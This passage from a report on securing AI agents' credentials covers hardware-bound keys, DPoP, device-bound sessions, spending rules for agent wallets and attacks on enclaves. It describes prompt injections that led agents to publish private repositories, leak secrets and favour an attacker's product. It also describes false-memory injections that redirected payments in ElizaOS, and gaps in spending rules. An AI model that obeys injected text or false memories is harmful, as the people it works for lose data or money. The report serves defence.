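4. Approval. Publishing is on the approval list, so the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer's passkey signs a hash of the whole request, including npm's random number, so nobody can reuse the approval for version 2.4.2.
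5. Signature. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key and attaches the approval.
6. Verification. npm checks both signatures, the random number, the mandate and a counter that must rise with every signature. A counter that fails to rise suggests that someone has cloned the key, and npm revokes it.
7. Upload. npm issues a short-lived access token, and the runtime uses it to upload the package.

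The approval covers "the action being authorized", but Ganesan does not say whether this includes a hash of the package file. If the approval includes only the package's name and version, malware on the laptop could swap the file between steps 4 and 7. If it includes a hash, npm could reject a swapped file, though the developer would still need to review the code somewhere the malware could not reach.

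### The token issued after login

The access token in the last step could undo all this protection if it were a bearer token, as most session tokens are. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) writes that even the most careful login produces "a simple string of characters" that anyone can use. The Bybit thieves used stolen session tokens to get into Safe's cloud account.

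Ganesan's design therefore uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension of OAuth that ties a token to a key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define how it works. When a program asks for a token, it sends its public key and a signature, and the service ties the token to that key. Every later request must include the token and a newly signed proof, which contains:

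- the request's method and address, without any values after a question mark
- the time and a unique identifier
- a hash of the token
- a random value from the server, if the server requires one

The server compares these with the request. A thief who has only the token cannot sign a proof, and one who also copies a proof can use it only for the same method and address, and only for a short time. If the server stores identifiers, the copied proof will not work a second time.

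Malware on the host can still request new proofs while the key is available. It can also request proofs dated in the future and use them elsewhere later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work to avoid the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent proofs from being prepared ahead of time by requiring them to include a random value that nobody can know in advance.

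The proof also omits the body of the request. If Stripe used DPoP, a proof for a 50-euro refund would work equally well for a 4,800-euro refund, because the amount is in the body. Encryption protects the amount in transit, but a program on the host could change it before the request is sent.

Speed may be a problem too. The TPM in Sambrook and Sovio's experiment took about 0.35 seconds per request. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 requests would wait nearly six minutes for signatures.

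### Browser sessions tied to a device

Websites keep users logged in with cookies, which malware can copy from the browser's files. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google designed with Microsoft, makes stolen cookies expire quickly. After login, the browser creates a key in the computer's security chip. The website then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must sign with the key to get each new one. This needs far fewer signatures than DPoP, but a stolen cookie still works until it expires.

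DBSC spread quickly in 2026. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced it in April for Chrome 146 on Windows. By late May, Google had turned it on by default there for its business customers, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026). The Mac version followed in August, according to *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026). *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025, last updated October 2026) also lists Microsoft's Edge 147. Apple had announced no plans for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had taken a negative position.

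Each website also has to add support. Report URI, a web security service, has offered DBSC at every login since September 1, and three weeks later 67.7% of its active sessions used it. Helme warns that other sites may see different results because most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals. The hosting company Vercel began a gradual rollout in November (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). Vercel is also working on DPoP for its command-line tool, which may matter more for coding agents, since they mostly use command lines.

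Ackerman and colleagues, who work at Google, report a "significant reduction in session theft" but give no figure. However, according to W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), any program running as the user can probably still obtain signatures. An attacker then has to work from the victim's computer, where security software is more likely to detect the attack. A more serious problem is that malware already present at login can tie the session to its own key.

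### Five incidents, judged on paper

Ganesan compared the Agent Authenticator with five incidents from 2025 and 2026, making qualitative judgments based on incident reports. Ganesan has not built a full version and has no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack.

| Incident | What happened | Expected outcome | Ganesan's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub prompt injection | A bug report led an agent to publish private repositories | Contained | The mandate names the repositories the agent may use |
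| Comment and Control | The title of a proposed code change made agents in automated build jobs leak secrets | Blocked | The agents' environment contains no secrets |
| Coding-agent exploits | Branch names and settings files were used to extract tokens and bypass safeguards | Contained | The checks run outside the agent |
| Nx | Malicious packages collected credentials from developers' machines | Blocked | No credentials are on the disk |
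| Shai-Hulud | A worm published itself with stolen tokens | Blocked | Each release needs approval, and keys do not work on other machines |

The judgment on Nx is too optimistic. The design protects the agent's credentials, but the Nx script also took the developers' own. A developer who gave an agent hardware keys and kept a personal npm token in a file would still have lost the token.

For Shai-Hulud, the approval requirement is the stronger of the two reasons, because the worm ran on its victims' machines and did not need to take a key elsewhere. The outcome would have depended on whether developers rejected releases they had not started, and Ganesan acknowledges that approval requests may cause fatigue.

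The GitHub case depends on how someone writes the mandate. If an agent works on both a private and a public repository, its mandate has to name both, and a hidden instruction could still make it copy code from one to the other.

### Which program is asking

The design's main weakness is that hardware cannot identify which local program is requesting a signature, even though it can prevent the key from being copied. The authenticator identifies programs by process lineage, the operating system's record of which program started which. It signs only for programs it launched and their descendants, and checks their code signatures where the system allows.

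Malware that a user opened from an email would fail this test, but a malicious package that the agent installed might pass, because its installation script would be a descendant of the agent. The script could then, without fresh approval, request anything the mandate allows.

The design does not cover attackers with administrator rights, who can defeat the lineage check completely because it is ordinary software. Such an attacker could not copy the hardware keys or forge an approval from the developer's phone, but could presumably replace the runtime and give the authenticator a false service name, much as Lundberg described for browsers. The damage is therefore limited to the actions that the mandate allows without approval, and a careful developer would keep that list short.

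Services would at least know how strong the protection was. Ganesan defines four levels, from 0 for keys in software to 3 for keys in an enclave that also isolates the agent's code. A laptop with a TPM typically reaches level 2, where the key is in hardware but the surrounding software is not isolated. npm could require level 2 and a person's approval for a release. Level 3 is mostly for cloud servers, and researchers have broken some of the enclaves it relies on. For laptops, Ganesan suggests studying whether agents could run in small virtual machines that provide their own attestation.

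The design would also make misuse easier to trace. The authenticator signs a record of every request it accepts or refuses, and each record includes a hash of the previous one. Every signature it sends to a service carries the latest hash, so outsiders could detect if an attacker deleted records from the laptop.

### Passing authority to other agents

An agent may give part of its work to a second agent. In Ganesan's design, the second agent gets a mandate that can only be narrower than the first agent's. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built and tested a small broker that applies the same rule. Each agent receives a short-lived token tied to its identity, and the broker checks the token before every action.

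They compared the broker with a setup in which all agents shared one bearer token. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised second agent could perform all 8,100 available actions with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay would hardly matter.

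These results mainly confirm that the code works as intended. The 1.5 actions are exactly the ones the first agent had delegated, and any correctly built token system should reject random forgeries. The tests used no AI model, and the researchers' company, VotalAI, sells a related product. In the most useful test, the broker failed as the researchers had expected, because a stolen token worked when the attacker could present the victim's identity. The broker relies on something else to identify each program reliably, which is the problem Ganesan leaves unsolved on laptops.

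### Signed mandates for shopping

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses three signed mandates for a purchase. The intent mandate records what the customer wants, the cart mandate records the chosen goods and price, and the payment mandate authorizes the transfer. Nobody can change a mandate after the customer approves it.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether prompt injection could affect what the customer is asked to approve. They built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the customer's wishes. In a second experiment, a malicious customer claimed to be someone else, and the agent disclosed another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials.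 The signatures remained valid in both experiments.

The researchers measured only the ranking, and customers still had to approve the cart, so the first result does not show that customers would buy the wrong shoes. The trials were also few and used one older model. But they illustrate a limit of signatures, because the customer approves the intent mandate before the agent reads any product descriptions, and "outdoor basketball shoes" is broad enough to include the attacker's product. A maximum price in that mandate would limit the loss but would not improve the choice.

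The data leak, by contrast, happened because a model decided whose records to release and sometimes accepted a false identity typed by the customer. Ordinary code that used the identity from the login would have prevented this. Ganesan's runtime similarly takes the service's name from the connection, not from the agent.

### Standards work

Agents can use signing keys only where services accept them. Ganesan therefore proposes connecting the design to existing systems such as OAuth, git and SSH. For services that support none of these, the authenticator would obtain an ordinary token and hide it from the model, much as a proxy does.

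In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, announced a working group on authentication for agents, with leaders from CVS Health, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Okta (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A second group, led by Visa and Mastercard, is developing specifications for payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* lists the aims as verifiable instructions from users, authentication of agents and trusted delegation for purchases. These overlap closely with Ganesan's mandates and agent keys. Ganesan also notes that the US standards agency NIST has begun a project on identity for software and AI agents.

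Adoption could take years, since many services for agents lack even basic protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which over 40% offered their tools with no authentication. The same researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

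## Agent wallets that sign without a person

Ganesan's signing keys would work only with services that agree to accept them. Cryptocurrency networks already accept a signature from anyone with the right key, so companies such as Coinbase, an exchange, and Turnkey, a wallet infrastructure company, can sell signing wallets for agents today. In their designs, the provider keeps the private key in an enclave, and fixed rules replace the person who presses the button on a hardware wallet. The agent can then pay without waiting for a person's approval.

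### From request to signature

Suppose the small firm gives its invoice agent a Turnkey wallet containing 50,000 USDC. Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets* and *End-User Delegated Agent Signing* describe the setup and the payments.

1. Setup. Turnkey generates the wallet's private key in an enclave. The firm creates a separate user for the agent, with its own key pair, and gives Turnkey only the public key. The agent has no permissions until the firm writes rules for it.
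2. Request. The agent prepares a payment and signs the request with its own key, which shows Turnkey who is asking.
3. Check. One enclave extracts the details of the payment, and another compares them with the firm's rules.
4. Signature. If the rules allow the payment, a third enclave decrypts the wallet's key, signs and discards the readable copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes this arrangement, which runs on its servers.

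The agent never has the wallet's key, but it has a key of its own. Turnkey's sample code reads that key from an environment variable, where malware like the Nx script could find it. A thief who copied it could use any computer to request any payment the rules allow, until the firm deleted the agent's user. Turnkey recommends keeping the key in a secrets manager and replacing it often.

Coinbase also generates and uses wallet keys only in an enclave. Coinbase explains that a developer's program needs both a general API key and a separate "wallet secret" to make sensitive requests. For the simpler wallet in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the user signs in with a code sent by email. An agent that can read its owner's mailbox might be able to complete that step itself.

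### Where the rules run

A spending rule is only as strong as the component that enforces it.

| Where the rule runs | Who can remove or avoid it | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's computer | The agent, or malware with the user's rights | Requests sent by other software |
| Provider's signer | The account's administrators and the provider | What happens after it signs |
| Smart contract | Whoever can change the contract's rules | Other networks, and token approvals already given |

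Rules on the agent's own computer can catch mistakes, but an agent that can run commands may be able to edit those rules. An instruction to the model, such as "ask before paying", is even weaker.

Turnkey applies its rules inside an enclave, so software on the agent's computer cannot bypass them. "Root" users can bypass the rules, and Turnkey warns operators never to make an agent a root user. But one of its setup methods temporarily gives the agent root powers, which the agent may keep if a later step fails. Turnkey also offers instructions that let an AI assistant perform the whole setup. That assistant would presumably need root credentials, so the operator should not also use it to read invoices.

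Other providers restrict changes to the rules. According to Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, an API key needs a special permission to change them, and the firm can withhold that permission from the agent. Cobo fixes an agent's spending limits once its agreement with the user takes effect.

A smart contract can enforce rules even if the signer fails. The firm's account is then a program on the blockchain, like Bybit's wallet, and the network applies its rules no matter who signs. Such accounts often use session keys, which are temporary keys that the contract accepts for certain actions until a set time, while the owner's main key stays elsewhere. A thief who copied the agent's session key would still face the contract's limits. Those limits no longer hold if an attacker replaces the contract's rules, as the Bybit thieves did.

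Providers can also set time limits on signing access at the signer. Coinbase lets a user grant a program signing access that expires at a set time, and either the user or the developer can revoke it sooner. Turnkey offers sessions that give signing access for a set period.

### Twenty payments of 100 dollars

Suppose the firm limits its agent to 100 dollars per payment and 20 payments a day. The most it can lose is then

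L = 100 × 20 × d + U

where d is the number of days on which the thief can spend and U is everything that can leave the wallet without being counted. If U is zero, the firm can lose 2,000 dollars a day. A theft that starts on Friday evening and ends on Monday morning touches four calendar days, so it can cost 8,000 dollars. If the firm has three such wallets with separate limits, the total triples.

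Circle, which issues USDC, offers spending limits per payment, day, week and month. The default limit is 100 USDC a month. A daily limit of 2,000 dollars would have the same effect as counting 20 payments.

The hard part is making U zero. Turnkey's sample spending cap blocks any transaction that sends more than 0.5 ether. A USDC payment sends no ether, so this cap would not stop the agent from sending all 50,000 USDC at once. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* includes a similar ether limit and also a dollar limit, which counts the total market value of the ether, tokens and collectibles in a transaction. The dollar limit applies to each transaction separately, so it does not cap the day's total. It also has no effect on test networks, so the firm cannot test it there.

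Rules can also cancel each other out. Turnkey's guide gives four examples:

- The agent may sign transactions from its wallet.
- The agent may trade through one exchange's contract.
- The agent may not send more than 0.5 ether at a time.
- The agent may send more than 0.1 ether if a person also approves.

Turnkey allows a request if any permission covers it and no prohibition does. If a firm installed all four rules, the general permission to sign would let the agent send up to 0.5 ether to anyone. The rules restricting the agent to one exchange and requiring a person's approval would have no effect. Coinbase applies the first rule that matches, so a broad permission at the top of the list can cause the same problem.

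### Approvals that move money later

A token approval instructs a token's contract to let another address withdraw up to a set amount. Exchanges use approvals to collect the tokens customers want to sell. Signing an approval moves no money, so a rule that counts only transfers counts it as zero. If the agent approved 50,000 USDC for an attacker's address, the attacker could withdraw all of it later. The signer could not block this, because the withdrawal needs no signature from the firm's wallet. U would be $50,000, which is 25 times the daily limit.

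Fireblocks, which provides wallets to institutions, warns that its policies do not cover some actions that give others access to assets without transferring them. Circle counts the full amount of an approval toward its spending limit when the agent requests it. Coinbase's dollar limit covers both the assets a transaction transfers and those it exposes to others.

An approval can also be a signed message rather than a transaction, so a rule about transactions may not cover it. Coinbase has separate rules for messages. It also lets programs request a signature on a bare hash, but its rules can only allow all such requests or none. The firm should allow none, since the hash could be that of an approval or of an EIP-7702 delegation like the one that gave thieves control of a Binance hot wallet in October 2026. Coinbase refuses any request that no rule permits, so these requests are blocked unless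 the firm chooses to allow them.

Deleting the agent's user at Turnkey stops new signatures immediately but does not cancel approvals the agent has already obtained. The firm has to revoke those on the blockchain.

### The right address and the wrong recipient

Coinbase's address rule checks a transaction's "to" field against a list. In a token payment, that field contains the address of the token's contract, and the recipient's address is elsewhere in the data. An example list in Coinbase's *EVM Policies* has two approved addresses, one of which is the USDC contract on the Base network. With only that rule, a wallet could send USDC to anyone. The firm would also need Coinbase's rule for transaction data, which can check the recipient.

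Turnkey's more detailed example permits one token-swapping function of one exchange contract. The sample rule does not check the field for the address that receives the purchased tokens, so the agent could use the approved exchange to buy tokens for a stranger. Turnkey can check individual fields like this one if the firm uploads a description of the contract.

Even a correct address may not identify the recipient. Some exchanges collect many customers' deposits at one address and use a reference number to tell them apart. If the firm approved that address, the agent could pay any of those customers.

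MetaMask's wallet for agents adds a broader check. Its service may simulate a transaction and scan it for threats. If it finds one, it waits for a person to approve the transaction by phone or email. This can catch dangers that no list covers, but the person then has to judge the requests that are hardest to understand.

### False memories

An agent can also ask for the wrong payment because its memory contains false information. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the AI model, but the model decides when to make a payment.

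The researchers first sent an ElizaOS agent a reply on X that asked for 0.001 ether. The agent paid on a test network, and then with real money on the main Ethereum network. The researchers could prevent this by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

That defense failed against false memories. ElizaOS stored conversations from all users and platforms in one database and showed them to the model in later conversations. The researchers added a false record through a message on Discord, a chat service. When another user later asked the agent on X to send ether, the agent sent it to the researchers' address, this time on a test network. They also redirected a test payment by another agent whose database they had altered directly. Neither attack required the wallet's key, and in both cases the user had asked for a payment.

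Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, to measure the problem. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Claude Sonnet on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks. False memories worked better than ordinary prompt injection on every model. Ordinary injections almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model in the study.

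The benchmark inserted the false record directly into the model's context, so these rates don't account for whether a real attacker could plant the memory and get the agent to retrieve it. The models are also old, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

The researchers tested two kinds of defense:

- Warnings and confirmation. Telling the model to be cautious, or to ask the user before paying, greatly reduced prompt injection but did much less against false memories. The request for confirmation was only an instruction to the model, and some false memories claimed that the user had already approved. That claim would not have worked on a Ledger device, which needs a real press of a button.
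- Training. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories. Successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 to 2, and the share of tasks the model completed correctly under attack rose from 44.6% to 85.1%.

The training result is impressive but covers only single-step tasks. The researchers report no test against attackers who adapt to the training.

Patlan and colleagues also consider a fixed list of recipients, but say it would be impractical for people who often pay new addresses. They regard confirmation by a person as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. For a firm with regular suppliers, though, a list at the signer looks like the better first defense. It would have blocked both the payment requested on X and the redirected one, regardless of the model's output. Training could then reduce mistaken payments to recipients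 on the list.

### A theft from aixbt

On March 18, 2025, a thief took 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, from aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X and had its own wallet. According to its maintainer, who uses the name rxbt, someone got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two false replies that prompted it to transfer the money.

As in the Bybit and Binance thefts, the thief used a channel the system trusted and did not need to copy the wallet's key. A list of approved recipients, enforced by the signer, would probably have prevented the transfer. The limits in the example above would have capped the loss at 2,000 dollars that day, provided they counted transfers by every route. Neither protection would have worked if the same dashboard could change the rules.

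### What attestation proves

Customers of an enclave-based wallet rely on the enclave to run the code that the provider describes. Attestation lets them check this. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains how it works:

1. The processor records what software the enclave is running, usually as a hash.
2. It signs this record with an attestation key derived from a secret in the chip.
3. The customer's software uses certificates from the chipmaker to check that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
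4. It then compares the recorded hash with the hash of the code it expects.

If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that a genuine chip is running that code. The check does not show that the code is free of mistakes, that the firm chose sensible spending rules or that the agent's request is honest.

An attestation also does not show who has physical control of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that Google publishes the startup software for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on suitable Intel hardware at home and get an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data center.

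### Three attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks that exploit this gap.

| Attack | Protection broken | Type of memory | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 |

All three attacks require physical access to the server, because the attacker must place a small circuit between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, but the same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result, and the attacks exploit this.

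In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation for software that runs without any protection. The researchers also extracted ordinary signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. An agent wallet's private key would be exposed in the same way if it were in the memory of a machine under attack.

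Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) places such physical attacks outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption with an update, so the affected chips will remain vulnerable.

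In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address. The chipmakers did state the limits of their products, but many services use enclaves so that customers do not have to trust the machine's operator, who always has physical access.

The danger to an agent wallet depends on who runs the server. In a well-guarded data center, an attacker would need help from an insider. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, gives maintenance staff as an example. Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a server, so the server's owner can carry out the attack with no time pressure. The WireTap researchers used a false attestation to join the test network of one such project, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

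Turnkey's enclaves use AWS Nitro, which the three 2025 attacks did not target. The Ritual essay points out that Nitro does not encrypt memory in this way and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. Turnkey's customers therefore already had to trust AWS, and the attacks change little for them.

Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys.

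### Proving who runs the machine

Since the chipmakers do not plan to fix the hardware, Sakurai proposes a way to check who is responsible for it. Every processor that supports these enclaves has a unique identifier. A cloud provider or bank would sign a certificate for each of its processors, and the customer's software would check that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. An attacker could not pass off a home server as one of the bank's, even after stealing the home server's attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to that server's processor.

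In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers. All these systems depend on the organization to guard its machines, and Sakurai does not consider attackers who can reach those machines.

The Ritual essay also warns that a US national security letter can compel a provider to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. To counter this, the essay recommends splitting secrets among several operators with MPC. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* goes further and suggests running a copy of the agent on each operator's server and making a payment only if enough copies agree. This would help if an attacker took over one server, but not if all the copies read the same false invoice.
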